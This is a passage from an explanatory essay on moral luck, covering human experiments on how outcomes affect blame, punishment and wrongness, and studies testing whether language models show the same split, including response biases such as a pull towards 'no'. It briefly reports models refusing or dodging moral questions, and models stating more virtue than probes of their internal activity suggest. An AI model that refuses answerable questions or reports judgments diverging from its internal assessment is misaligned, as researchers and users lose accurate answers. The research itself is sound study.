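Kneer and Skoczeń then tried to weaken the link. Asking 175 people to estimate the risk before they learned the ending did not significantly reduce any of the outcome effects. Asking people to think about how else the story might have ended helped somewhat. The most effective method was to have an expert state how likely the harm had been beforehand. According to Nobes and colleagues' summary, this substantially reduced the outcome's effect on perceived probability, negligence and blame, but reduced its effect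 on punishment less. This is better evidence for the indirect route than any mediation analysis, because the researchers fixed the perceived risk themselves and the effect on blame shrank.

People can be right to raise their estimate of the risk after an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all two-year-olds are placid and have a 2% chance of an accident if left by a bath, while the other half are restless and have a 20% chance. Before learning what happened to a boy left by a bath, a reader should put the risk at 11%. If he has an accident, he is ten times as likely to be restless as placid, so the reader should now think that his mother took a risk of about 18%. If he is safe, the estimate should fall to about 10%. A reader who thinks Anna took a bigger risk than Beth is therefore reasoning correctly.

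It does not follow that Anna was more negligent. Kneer and Machery point out that in both law and ethics, negligence generally depends on the risk when the person acted, judged without knowing the result. But a mother usually knows whether her son is restless, so the accident is some evidence that Anna ignored what she knew about him. The flood is much weaker evidence against Ms Russel. If nobody saw the downpour coming, it reveals little that she could have found out in advance, and people who think her more negligent because of it are probably mistaken.

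Kneer and Skoczeń argue that the shift is generally a mistake because it mostly disappears when people see both endings. In their second experiment, 84 people read about two farmers who made the same decision, only one of whom suffered a flood. About 80% of people rated the risk the same for both farmers, if answers within five percentage points count as equal because the slider was hard to set exactly.

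That test cannot separate error from reasonable inference. Someone who reads both stories can see that the farmers faced the same risk, so a careful reasoner would also give them the same estimate. Nobes and colleagues make a similar point about Garmess. Readers who learn that Drake was a burglar may never consider that he could have been anyone else, while those who learn that he was the boyfriend realise that Garmess should have found out who was there. Showing people both endings makes them all consider that possibility. Most of these stories don't specify the size of the risk, so it is reasonable to infer something about it from the result. That inference is an error when the story has already established what the agent could have known.

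### What remains of the split

Perceived negligence helps explain why outcomes affect wrongness at all, but it does little to explain why they affect some judgments more than others. In the first Garmess experiment, it added 1.66 points to punishment, 1.68 to blame and 1.55 to wrongness. These increases are about the same size, so they cancel out of the question-by-outcome interaction. In the second experiment, perceived negligence added less to punishment than to blame or wrongness, which would have reduced that interaction.

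The split between punishment and wrongness therefore remains when researchers hold negligence fixed, because it comes from the direct effect. That effect made up about 85% of the total effect on punishment in Nobes and Martin's first study, two-thirds in the flood story and just over half in the second Garmess experiment. It was small only when both endings involved a death. It also seems to require some negligence, since few people punished an agent severely for a death that they thought nobody could have been expected to prevent.

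In these experiments, outcomes had little or no direct effect on blame, so blame again resembles wrongness. But all of the experiments asked how "blameworthy" the agent was, and no one held negligence fixed while asking Cushman's question about how much blame the agent deserves. With Cushman's wording, burning her partner raised the innocent Jenny's blame more than it raised the wrongness of her behaviour, and perceived carelessness alone would not explain that difference.

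Attempted harm needs a different explanation, because the malicious Jenny expects her partner to be burned, so she has overlooked nothing. Yet her partner's lucky escape reduced judgments of blame and punishment more than judgments of wrongness.

*Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* argues for an alternative explanation, that people use harm as a proxy for mental states such as malice. Jenny might seem more determined, and so more malicious, when she succeeds than when she fails, since Cushman's stories gave her wishes and expectations but not their strength. But extra malice should increase judgments of wrongness at least as much as blame, and Cushman found that outcomes affected blame more than wrongness.

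The poppy-seed story is even harder to explain this way, because more people let Brown go unpunished when Smith died of the hazelnuts. If people were using the harm to judge how dangerous or malicious Brown was, the death should have made them harsher or made no difference. Any explanation of this leniency has to include the fact that Brown did not cause the death.

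## Whether language models show the same split

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to continue text by training on large amounts of human writing. Developers then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. In either step, a model could learn that people blame a drunk driver who kills a girl more than one who hits a tree, but think both drove equally badly. It could also learn a simpler rule, that bad outcomes call for harsher moral judgments whatever the question.

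A limited search of work published up to late 2026 found no test that could distinguish these possibilities. Several studies have covered parts of the problem, but the one closest to Cushman's used models now several generations old.

### What a full test needs

A full test would repeat Cushman's design with current models, varying belief, desire and outcome separately and asking all four moral questions. With four questions for each of Cushman's 64 scenarios, there would be 256 prompts. Each prompt could go into a fresh conversation to keep earlier answers from affecting later ones. Earlier answers may have had that effect when Kneer and Machery asked people all four questions together. Researchers would then calculate the question-by-outcome interaction in scale points for the models and for people who answered the same questions.

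The stories should be new, because Cushman's have been in print since 2008 and a model may have learned their results. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) raise this problem about famous experiments. But they also found close matches between models and people on experiments that were very recent or still in manuscript, so memorised results probably don't fully explain the matches.

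The stories should also state beliefs and desires outright, as Cushman's do, instead of calling a harm intentional. In Knobe's experiment on side effects, 82% of people said that a company chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 23% said that he helped it intentionally. When Almeida and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro, the models said "intentionally" every time in the harm case and never in the help case. The models' use of the word depended even more than people's on whether the result was good or bad.

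Researchers would also need to test models with and without a reasoning step before the answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked models to rate blame and punishment in stories of negligence, and steered them towards anger with one technique. Anger tended to raise both ratings when reasoning was on, as it does in people, but when reasoning was off the effect shrank, disappeared or reversed in some models. The experiment varied emotion, not outcome, so it provides no evidence about the split, but an outcome effect might also depend on whether reasoning is on.

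### The flood story in four older models

Almeida and colleagues came closest to a full test when they repeated two experiments by Kneer and Skoczeń about the farmer who houses her workers beside a river. They tested GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro, all released in 2023. In each experiment, they requested 100 sets of answers from each model and told the models to return only numbers, with no reasoning.

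In the first experiment, each conversation presented only one outcome, either a flood or no flood. The model estimated the risk of a flood, was told what happened, and then rated the probability of a flood, whether the farmer had good reason to expect none, and her recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment. In GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the flood changed all six ratings, with effects from d = 1.43 to d = 5.97. The largest outcome effect among people was d = .83.

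The models therefore rated the farmer as more negligent after a flood, even though the farmer's decision was the same. People also reason from what happened to what the agent must have been thinking, which Kupfer and colleagues call "backwards inference."

Gemini Pro is hard to assess because it produced only 28 usable sets of answers in the first experiment and 27 in the second. In the first, the flood changed its ratings of probability and of the farmer's reasons, but had no detectable effect on blame or punishment. With so few answers, this result may be due more to Gemini Pro's trouble with the format than to how it weighs outcomes.

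In the second experiment, each conversation contained both endings. GPT-4 now gave the lucky and unlucky farmers much the same ratings for probability, reasons, recklessness and negligence. In all 99 usable sets of answers, it put the chance of a flood at 50% for both. But its ratings of blame and punishment still differed widely between the two farmers. People had shown a weaker form of the same pattern, in which the outcome had small effects on every rating except blame and punishment.

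GPT-4 rated the two farmers about equally negligent, so perceived negligence can't explain why it blamed the unlucky one more, and the outcome's effect on blame looks direct in the terms of mediation analysis. The outcome affected GPT-4's answers about what the farmer deserved more than its answers about how careless she was. Neither experiment asked about wrongness or permissibility, so this split is not the same as Cushman's. GPT-4 would differ from Cushman's respondents on the central point if the outcome affected its wrongness ratings as much as its blame ratings.

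Claude 2.1 showed a similar separation in a more extreme form. The table gives its outcome effects as Cohen's d.

| Rating by Claude 2.1 | One ending in the conversation | Both endings in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Good reason to expect no flood | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

Seeing both endings usually makes people treat the lucky and unlucky agents more alike. Showing Claude 2.1 both endings reduced the effect of outcome on the first three ratings but increased it on blame and punishment. For Llama 2, the effect increased on nearly all the ratings, including negligence. Models released within a few months of one another responded differently to the same design change, which is a reason not to generalise from any of them to the models of 2026.

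Another experiment in the same set bears on the causal process in Cushman's model. Two employees, Suzy and Billy, arrive in a room at nine, though their boss has forbidden Billy to be there, and their presence sets off a motion detector. When both of them are needed to trigger the detector, people call Billy more of a cause if he broke a rule by coming. All four models did the same. When either person would have been enough, people call the rule-breaker less of a cause. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro instead called him more of a cause (d = 1.20 and 0.71), while Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 leaned the same way as people, but not clearly.

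A model that readily treats a wrongdoer as a cause might not show blame blocking. In the poppy-seed story, some people let Brown go unpunished, apparently because the hazelnuts killed Smith. A model that counted Brown as partly a cause of the death might be less likely to let him go unpunished. Almeida and colleagues did not test this kind of story.

### Why the models' effects look so large

The models' d of 5.97 is about seven times the largest effect found in people, .83, but that ratio exaggerates how much more outcomes mattered to the models. Much of the gap comes from the standard deviation, because d is the difference in ratings divided by it. In the experiment with one ending per conversation, the standard deviation averaged 1.62 for people and 0.88 for the models. If a flood added 1.34 points to the ratings of both, d would be .83 for people and 1.52 for the models, almost twice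 as large.

The two standard deviations also measure different things. The human one reflects disagreement among people, whereas the model's reflects randomness in how the program selects each word. Researchers control that randomness through a setting called temperature. Almeida and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.2 because its answers hardly varied at the default. At a lower temperature, the standard deviation would probably have been smaller and d larger, even with the same average ratings.

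Raw scale points avoid this problem, but Almeida and colleagues plotted the average ratings for the flood story without tabulating them. The effects can still be roughly converted to points by multiplying them by 0.88, an average standard deviation over several models and ratings. The smallest effect, 1.43, comes to about 1.3 points, close to the largest human effect, and Claude 2.1's effect on blame, 4.47, comes to about 3.9 points. Claude 2.1's answers on blame must have varied less than people's usually did, because a d of 4.47 with a standard deviation of 1.62 would require a gap of more than seven points, and a seven-point scale allows a gap of at most six.

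The models probably responded more strongly to the flood on some questions, but by a smaller factor than d suggests. Almeida and colleagues attribute the exaggeration partly to reduced variation.

The same problem can distort the comparison between questions, on which the split depends. In the first experiment, Claude 2.1's effect size (d) was larger for blame than for punishment, the reverse of the usual human order. But if the standard deviation was 0.9 for its blame ratings and 1.4 for its punishment ratings, the flood would have added about four points to each, and the interaction between question and outcome would be zero. Without the average ratings, readers cannot tell whether Claude 2.1 gave outcomes more weight for blame than for punishment.

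### Responsibility without a penalty

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found, using stories about scarce medical treatment, that newer models' answers also depend on which moral question they are asked. The study tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, seven of them both with and without a reasoning step. In the main stories, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of harmful behaviour and gets the kidney because Patient B has drunk heavily, used drugs, smoked or eaten badly.

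The models rated whether Patient B was responsible for the behaviour, for the illness and for being denied the kidney, each on a five-point scale. They also chose whether the kidney should go to Patient A, to Patient B or to one of them at random. An earlier study had asked people the same questions.

Models and people gave almost identical average ratings of responsibility for the behaviour, at 4.43 and 4.42. Models that reasoned first also came close to people on the other two questions, while models that didn't reason first assigned less responsibility. Most people gave the kidney to Patient A, but the models generally chose to allocate it at random and rated it unfair to use B's behaviour against him or her. Turning on reasoning raised the responsibility ratings in most model families but, if anything, made random allocation more common.

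This resembles a split between blame and punishment, but it doesn't test intent against outcome, because Patient B has kidney disease in every version and always loses the kidney. To measure an outcome effect, Hosseini and colleagues would have needed a version in which Patient B drank just as heavily but stayed healthy. They found a difference between the answers to different questions about the same outcome, and that difference could be large even if the interaction were zero.

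Withholding a kidney also probably doesn't count as punishment, since the decision is about which of two patients to treat. A model may have learned a rule that doctors should not ration care by merit, and it could still recommend a long prison sentence for a poisoner.

The study did vary one part of the mental state, Patient B's knowledge of the health risks. B either knew the risks, didn't know but could easily have found out, or didn't know and had no way to find out. When B lacked the information, the models reduced B's responsibility more sharply than people did. This suggests that belief counts heavily in newer models' answers, at least when the question is about responsibility, but it doesn't show how much outcomes count.

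The wording of the question also affected the models' answers. When the question in some of the stories was whether Patient B was *at fault* for losing the kidney, rather than *responsible*, the models were much less willing than people to agree, even when the facts were the same. People's answers showed no comparable difference between the two words. Kneer and Machery's results suggest that people respond differently to "blame" and "blameworthy", so a test of models would need to include both and could not assume that models would show the same difference as people.

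Hosseini and colleagues asked the models the questions in sequence, as in the human study, then asked each question alone in a new conversation. The results were much the same, so the gap does not depend on earlier answers, as one might worry it does in the human experiments.

### Why matching human averages proves little

Models often reproduce people's average moral ratings very closely. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a well-known 2023 study in which Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with people on 464 moral scenarios and found a correlation of .95. But the scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone, and a model can achieve a high correlation across such a range just by separating mild wrongs from grave ones.

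The split involves much smaller differences. The table uses invented ratings to illustrate how a model could show no split at all and still match people's averages.

| Story | People, wrongness | People, blame | Model, wrongness | Model, blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign act | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accidental harm | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Attempted harm | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Intentional harm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

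For these people, harm adds one point to blame and nothing to wrongness, so the question-by-outcome interaction is 1. The model gives the same answer to both questions, and harm adds half a point to each, so its interaction is 0. The model's eight averages still correlate at .99 with the people's, because nearly all the variation comes from whether the story involves harmful intent, and the model reproduces that difference.

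High correlations can also hide wrong ratings for individual stories. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with 940 people on 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60. Across the situations, one model used only nine different scores and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. A model that rounds so coarsely could give Hal and Peter, the two drunk drivers, the same score on one question and scores a full step apart on another. The rounding could therefore create an apparent split or hide a real one.

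Replications of other psychology experiments suggest that models reproduce interactions less reliably than main effects. A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the others, such as the overall effect of outcome on moral ratings. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They counted a replication as successful if the model's result was significant and in the same direction as the original.

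| Model | Main effects reproduced | Interactions reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.7% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.6% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.2% | 62.9% |

The gap was wider in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024), which covered 133 published findings on media effects. Its simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects but only 6 of 22 interactions.

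Part of the gap may come from the human studies. An interaction combines the random error in four averages rather than two, so with groups of the same size and spread, its error is about 1.4 times that of a simple difference. Some published interactions are probably flukes, and failing to reproduce a fluke is not a flaw in a model. Still, when the success rate is between a quarter and two-thirds, human-like averages give little reason to assume that a model shows Cushman's interaction.

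A significant interaction in a model would also need careful interpretation. In Cui and colleagues' study, models produced a significant main effect in 68% to 83% of the cases where the original human experiments had found none. The models' effects were also two to three times as large as the human ones on a standard scale. Cui and colleagues suggest that models might be picking up real effects that inconsistency in human responses hides, or might be producing false ones.

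A model that exaggerates every effect could seem to separate the two questions more sharply than people do if researchers compare only scale points. Suppose harm adds 0.3 points to wrongness and 1 point to blame among people, and a model triples every effect. Harm then adds 0.9 points to wrongness and 3 to blame, and the interaction grows from 0.7 to 2.1. The effect on blame is still just over three times the effect on wrongness, as in people. Researchers could detect this by also comparing the outcome effect with the belief effect under each question, because exaggerating every effect equally would not change that ratio.

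Cui and colleagues also found that models did worse on socially sensitive topics, including ethics. The overall success rates may therefore overstate how well models do in experiments on moral judgment.

### Different motives behind the same verdict

A model may reach the same moral verdict as people but attribute different motives to the agent. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a physician who discovers that a colleague is billing for services never provided. The physician either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People and five models rated the physician's moral character and motives on six-point scales. The table shows how many points reporting the fraud added to the ratings, compared with keeping quiet.

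| Who gave the ratings | Moral character | Wish to help others | Wish to harm the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

These figures are in raw points, so low variation cannot have inflated them. Three of the models still raised their character ratings by roughly twice as much as people did, so the exaggeration isn't only a product of using d. Like people, all the models rated the physician more favorably for reporting fraud. But people thought the whistleblower was no more motivated to help others than the physician who kept quiet, and they suspected the whistleblower of more hostility. The models attributed much more concern for others to the whistleblower, and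 generally little extra hostility.

People who thought the physician wanted to harm the colleague tended to give lower character ratings, and this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. Wu and Dreher caution that the raters gave both judgments together, so the link does not show that any person or model worked out the motive first and based the character rating on it.

The difference persists in newer models. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave the story to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. All four attributed less hostility to the whistleblower than people did, by 0.08 to 1.71 points.

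Wu and Shi then examined the internal activity of a smaller model, Gemma 4 12B, to see whether it detected malice that it didn't report. They used a probe, a simple statistical tool that estimates from this activity how strongly a motive is present, and trained it on short texts that stated why someone had acted. For self-interest and the wish to harm, the probe's readings and the model's own ratings did not clearly differ when the physician reported the fraud to the hospital or a regulator, so there was no sign of unreported malice. For duty and concern for others, the model's ratings were higher than the probe's readings, so it reported more virtue than its internal activity seemed to contain.

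Gemma's answers mentioned malice much more often once the story supplied a reason for it. In a parallel story about an insurance employee, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people, depending on the version, wrote that the employee wanted to harm or embarrass colleagues. Such a motive appeared in at most 1% of Gemma's answers, but in 55% to 93% after Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge.

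This is a strong reason to test the split with stories like Cushman's, which make explicit that Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand. If a story of attempted harm only implied malice, a model might assign little blame because it had inferred a kinder motive, and researchers could mistake this for leniency towards failed attempts. Models may treat carelessness differently from malice. In the flood story, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 readily inferred negligence from a bad result when they had only one ending to judge.

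## Response habits in models that can imitate or hide the split

When researchers ask a model how much punishment someone deserves instead of how wrong the act was, they often change more than the moral question. "Yes" may condemn the agent under one question and clear the agent under the other. A high number may be harsh on one scale and lenient on another, and the model may refuse one question more often. A model's habits in responding to such features can produce a question-by-outcome interaction even if it gives outcomes the same weight under every question, or hide one if it gives them different weights.

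### When a habit cancels

Many response habits neither imitate nor hide the split. If a model adds a point to every blame rating, with or without harm, the extra point cancels out of the interaction, as it does when people rate blame higher overall.

A response habit changes the measured outcome effect when it moves the answer for one ending more than for the other. This can happen because a rating scale has a maximum. Suppose that, on a scale that ends at 7, a model would rate Peter's blame for killing the girl at 7 and Hal's for hitting the tree at 5. If a habit adds a point, Hal's rating rises to 6 but Peter's stays at 7, and the outcome effect falls from 2 points to 1.

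Yes-or-no answers have the same problem at both ends, since a probability can't go below 0% or above 100%. A formula from Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, shows what follows. Adapted to a question about condemning an agent, it reads:

probability of condemning = σ((θ ± m) ÷ s), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

Here θ is how far the model leans towards condemning the agent, from −1 to 1, m is how strongly it favours one answer word, and s is how gradually its answers change as θ passes zero. The sign before m depends on which word means condemnation.

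If researchers turn Cushman's four questions into yes-or-no questions, answering "yes" condemns the agent on the wrongness, blame and punishment questions, but answering "no" condemns the agent on the permissibility question. Suppose a model's θ is 0 when an accident does no harm and 0.8 when it does harm, whichever question the model answers. Suppose the model also has a pull towards "no", with m and s both at 0.4, close to Huang's estimates for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning.

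| Question | Condemns without harm | Condemns with harm | Outcome effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either question, if the model had no pull | 50% | 88% | 38 points |
| "Was it wrong?" | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| "Was it permissible?" | 73% | 95% | 22 points |

The harm now seems to matter twice as much to wrongness as to permissibility, although the model has the same response habit under both questions. With milder stories, where θ is −0.8 without harm and 0 with it, the last two outcome effects would swap values. The same habit can therefore create a split in either direction, depending on the stories.

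The pull has the most effect when θ is near zero and the model could answer either way. Huang found this in real answers: the bias was largest near a model's tie point and disappeared in dilemmas that the model decided firmly. Intent and outcome conflict in accidents and failed attempts, so these cases, which are the most useful for measuring the split, may often fall near the tie point.

### The pull towards "no"

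Most evidence about this habit comes from asking for the same decision in two ways. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave moral dilemmas to people and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. They reworded the questions so that the same choice required a "yes" in one version and a "no" in the other. Most of the models favoured "no", so their advice could change with the wording. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, for everyday dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum *Am I the Asshole?*, the gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 in the four models.

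Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the version tuned as a chatbot had the bias, but the base model and a version tuned on psychology experiments did not. At least in Llama, the bias seems to come from chatbot training rather than from the human writing the model first learned from.

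These dilemmas are about what someone should do before anyone knows the result, so they can't show how much weight models give to intent or outcome. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. That might make them harsher on Jenny, who welds, than on John, who fails to test his paint. But both endings of a story contain the same act or omission, so this preference should mostly cancel when the two endings are compared.

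A preference for the word "no" is easy to confuse with a tendency to reject whatever answer the question proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on questions about legal texts, and its English results suggest a tendency to reject the proposed answer. Across 3,394 English questions, GPT-4o rejected the proposed answer 1,265 times when the question named both options, 2,145 times when rejecting it took a "no", and 1,918 times when the question was "Do you disagree…?" and rejecting it took a "yes". The other four models also rejected the proposed answer more often in the last two forms than in the first. Braun concluded that, in English, the models favoured "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing, but this was based on comparing "no" answers to the "disagree" question with rejections when the question named both options. A "no" to the "disagree"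 question accepts the proposed answer, so the two counts measure opposite responses.

Huang separated these possibilities in 20 moral dilemmas, using ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations and about 1.35 million requests. Each dilemma appeared with "Do you APPROVE…?" and with "Do you OPPOSE…?", and with "yes" printed first or "no" printed first. In further versions, neutral labels such as "A" and "B" stood for yes and no. Huang could then divide the answers into four parts:

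- **stance**, the course of action that the model favours
- **position**, a pull towards whichever option comes first or last
- **word**, a pull towards "yes" or "no" itself
- **verdict**, a pull towards affirming what the question proposes, whatever label carries the answer

The table gives three results for models without reasoning. A gap of −0.91 means that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to choose a course of action when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". The word and position figures add up to the gap, apart from rounding.

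| Model | Gap between "yes" and "no" versions | Word | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

GPT-5.6 Luna would pass the usual test, which looks only at the gap. But with neutral labels, it strongly tended to affirm what the question proposed. The verdict pull was 0.42 when Huang reversed the question by swapping "approve" for "oppose". When Huang rewrote the whole question instead, the pull fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, with margins of error that included zero.

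Turning on reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's gap by 0.70, but it didn't correct every habit. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest reasoning setting nearly removed the pull towards a position but left the pull towards a word. A model can also show a small gap because the dilemmas are easy for it. Gemini 3 Flash looked almost unbiased, but only three of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were near its tie point. GPT-5.4 mini showed almost no pull towards either word even though 17 of the 18 were near its tie point, which is much better evidence that it lacks the habit.

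In Huang's dilemmas, as in those of Cheung and colleagues, the model chooses between two courses of action, and the outcomes are never varied. These studies show that the instrument is unreliable and explain well why, but they can't show whether that unreliability distorts the effect of outcome on moral judgment.

### Which end of the scale is harsh

Rating scales avoid "yes" and "no", but a high rating can mean either a harsh or a lenient judgment. Cushman put the harsh end at 7 for all four questions. Kneer and Machery asked to what extent leaving the child was permissible, so a high rating on that question was lenient.

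A general preference for high numbers would make a model's ratings harsher on a wrongness scale and more lenient on a permissibility scale. If the preference adds the same amount to both endings, the difference between them doesn't change. Misreading the direction of the scale distorts the results more. Suppose a model should rate an act 4 without harm and 2 with harm, where 7 means fully permissible, but gives 4 and 6 because it treats high numbers as severe. When researchers reverse the scale to match the others, the act looks less serious with harm than without it, and an outcome effect of 2 points becomes −2. If the model makes this mistake in half of its answers, the average effect is zero.

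In Huang's study, models rated how acceptable or right a course of action was, or whether someone should take it, on scales that ran in either direction. Ratings of the same dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between forms of the question, on an axis from −1 to 1, which is far less than the largest yes-or-no biases. The choice of "acceptable", "right" or "should" accounted for 44.6% of this variation, and the direction of the scale for 19.9%. Another 25.3% arose because reversing the scale had different effects on different questions.

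That last figure is a reason for caution when comparing a wrongness scale with a permissibility scale that runs the other way. But scale direction would change the split only if it affected ratings of harmful and harmless endings differently, and the figure doesn't show that it does.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" also changed models' moral choices. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences did not hold up. If a study of the split used different labels for the wrongness and punishment questions, a model's preference for a label could be mistaken for a difference between the two judgments, especially in stories where the model is nearly tied between the options.

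### Refusals

A refusal removes an answer from the data, and models don't refuse at random. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated a study in which GPT-4o had seemed reluctant to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. The original prompt included the statement "You know the Trolley Problem" and the question "Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich changed one feature at a time and sent each version 100 times to each model. The table shows how often the models answered "yes".

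| Version of the prompt | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14% | 94% | 88% | 100% |
| Case described in full | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| "Is it morally permissible…?" | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

When asked the original question, GPT-4o answered "no" only 17% of the time, while 48% of its answers took no clear side and 21% were refusals. It was mostly avoiding the question, not choosing to let more people die. Himmelreich attributes this to the request for advice in "Should I…?" That can't be the whole cause, because the version with the full description kept the same question and got a "yes" every time. GPT-4o seems to have avoided answering only when the question asked for advice and mentioned a famous puzzle without describing it.

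The trolley study shows how refusals could imitate the split, although it doesn't test intent against outcome, since the number of deaths follows from the choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would recommend prison in 60 of 100 answers whether or not the victim is hurt. When the victim is hurt, it refuses in half of the cases where it would have recommended prison. If researchers drop the refusals, 30 of the remaining 70 answers recommend prison, or 43%, and the harm seems to make the model 17 points more lenient. If it refuses instead in half of the cases where it would not have recommended prison, the figure is 60 of 80, or 75%, and the harm seems to make it 15 points harsher. A model that refuses this way when asked about prison but not when asked about wrongness would show an interaction between question and outcome that has no moral basis.

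Refusals cluster in particular stories and settings. In Huang's study, the large majority were responses to two dilemmas about vets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 requests to rate those dilemmas in each of two configurations, but none of 480 when Huang gave it a fixed reasoning budget.

Some researchers press the model for an answer instead. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) describes sending a standard follow-up that asked the model to choose from the available options. This supplies the missing answers, but the model is then responding to a different prompt. If it refuses more often when the ending is harmful, it will also receive the follow-up more often for those endings, so the prompts will differ between endings too.

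A model's answers to the same question can also change over time. GPT-4o's answer to Himmelreich's original prompt was "yes" 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later, although the model version was the same. Researchers who collected wrongness judgments one week and punishment judgments the next could mistake such a change for a difference between the questions.

### The order and length of the answer

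Everyday disputes resemble the cases Cushman studied more than trolley problems do, because somebody has already acted. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from *Am I the Asshole?*, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. It had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B assign fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one.

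Asking models to explain their verdict before giving it, rather than after, changed 22.8% of verdicts. When the models received only the post, with no instructions, they wrote open-ended advice. Another model sorted that advice into the same categories. The share blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of answers contained no verdict.

These figures come from a sample with equal numbers of GPT-4.1's four kinds of verdict, so it had an unusually large share of posts where the model found everyone or no one at fault. Those verdicts changed most easily, which weakens the study's claim that the form of the prompt matters more than how the story is told. Removing the instructions also removed the request to assign blame, so the fall in blame may have come as much from the missing request as from the longer answers.

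If open-ended answers are more lenient by the same amount for harmful and harmless endings, the outcome effect, which is the difference between the two, doesn't change. A drop as large as the one from 38% to 9% is unlikely to be equal for both. When a harmless ending already attracts almost no blame, leniency mostly reduces blame for the harmful ending, so the outcome effect shrinks. A study that asked for a numerical rating of wrongness but a written answer about punishment could therefore miss that outcomes affect punishment more than wrongness.

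Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also had a model rewrite the posts while keeping the conflict the same. Small edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than verdicts ordinarily vary when a model judges the same post again. Shifting the point of view changed 24.3%. Telling the story in the third person had the largest effect, at 27.3%.

The other point-of-view version stayed in the first person but replaced "Am I the asshole?" with "Am I at fault?" and removed the forum's language, which changed 21.3% of verdicts. This comes close to testing a different moral question, since the original wording invites a judgment of the person and the new wording is about responsibility. The verdicts might therefore have changed because the two questions mean different things, although the rewriting also altered other details.

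Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewrites may make the narrator's intent more or less prominent, so this part of the study may be relevant to how intent affects judgment. It does not test the effect of outcome, because they did not give any post two different endings.

### When a small change alters the intent

A model can also have the opposite problem and barely respond to a change that matters. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, 374 people rated either the original or the reworded versions of 30 short descriptions on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both. The reworded versions kept most of the words but changed the meaning, sometimes with a single letter. The table shows some of the changes that bear on intent, risk or outcome.

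| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
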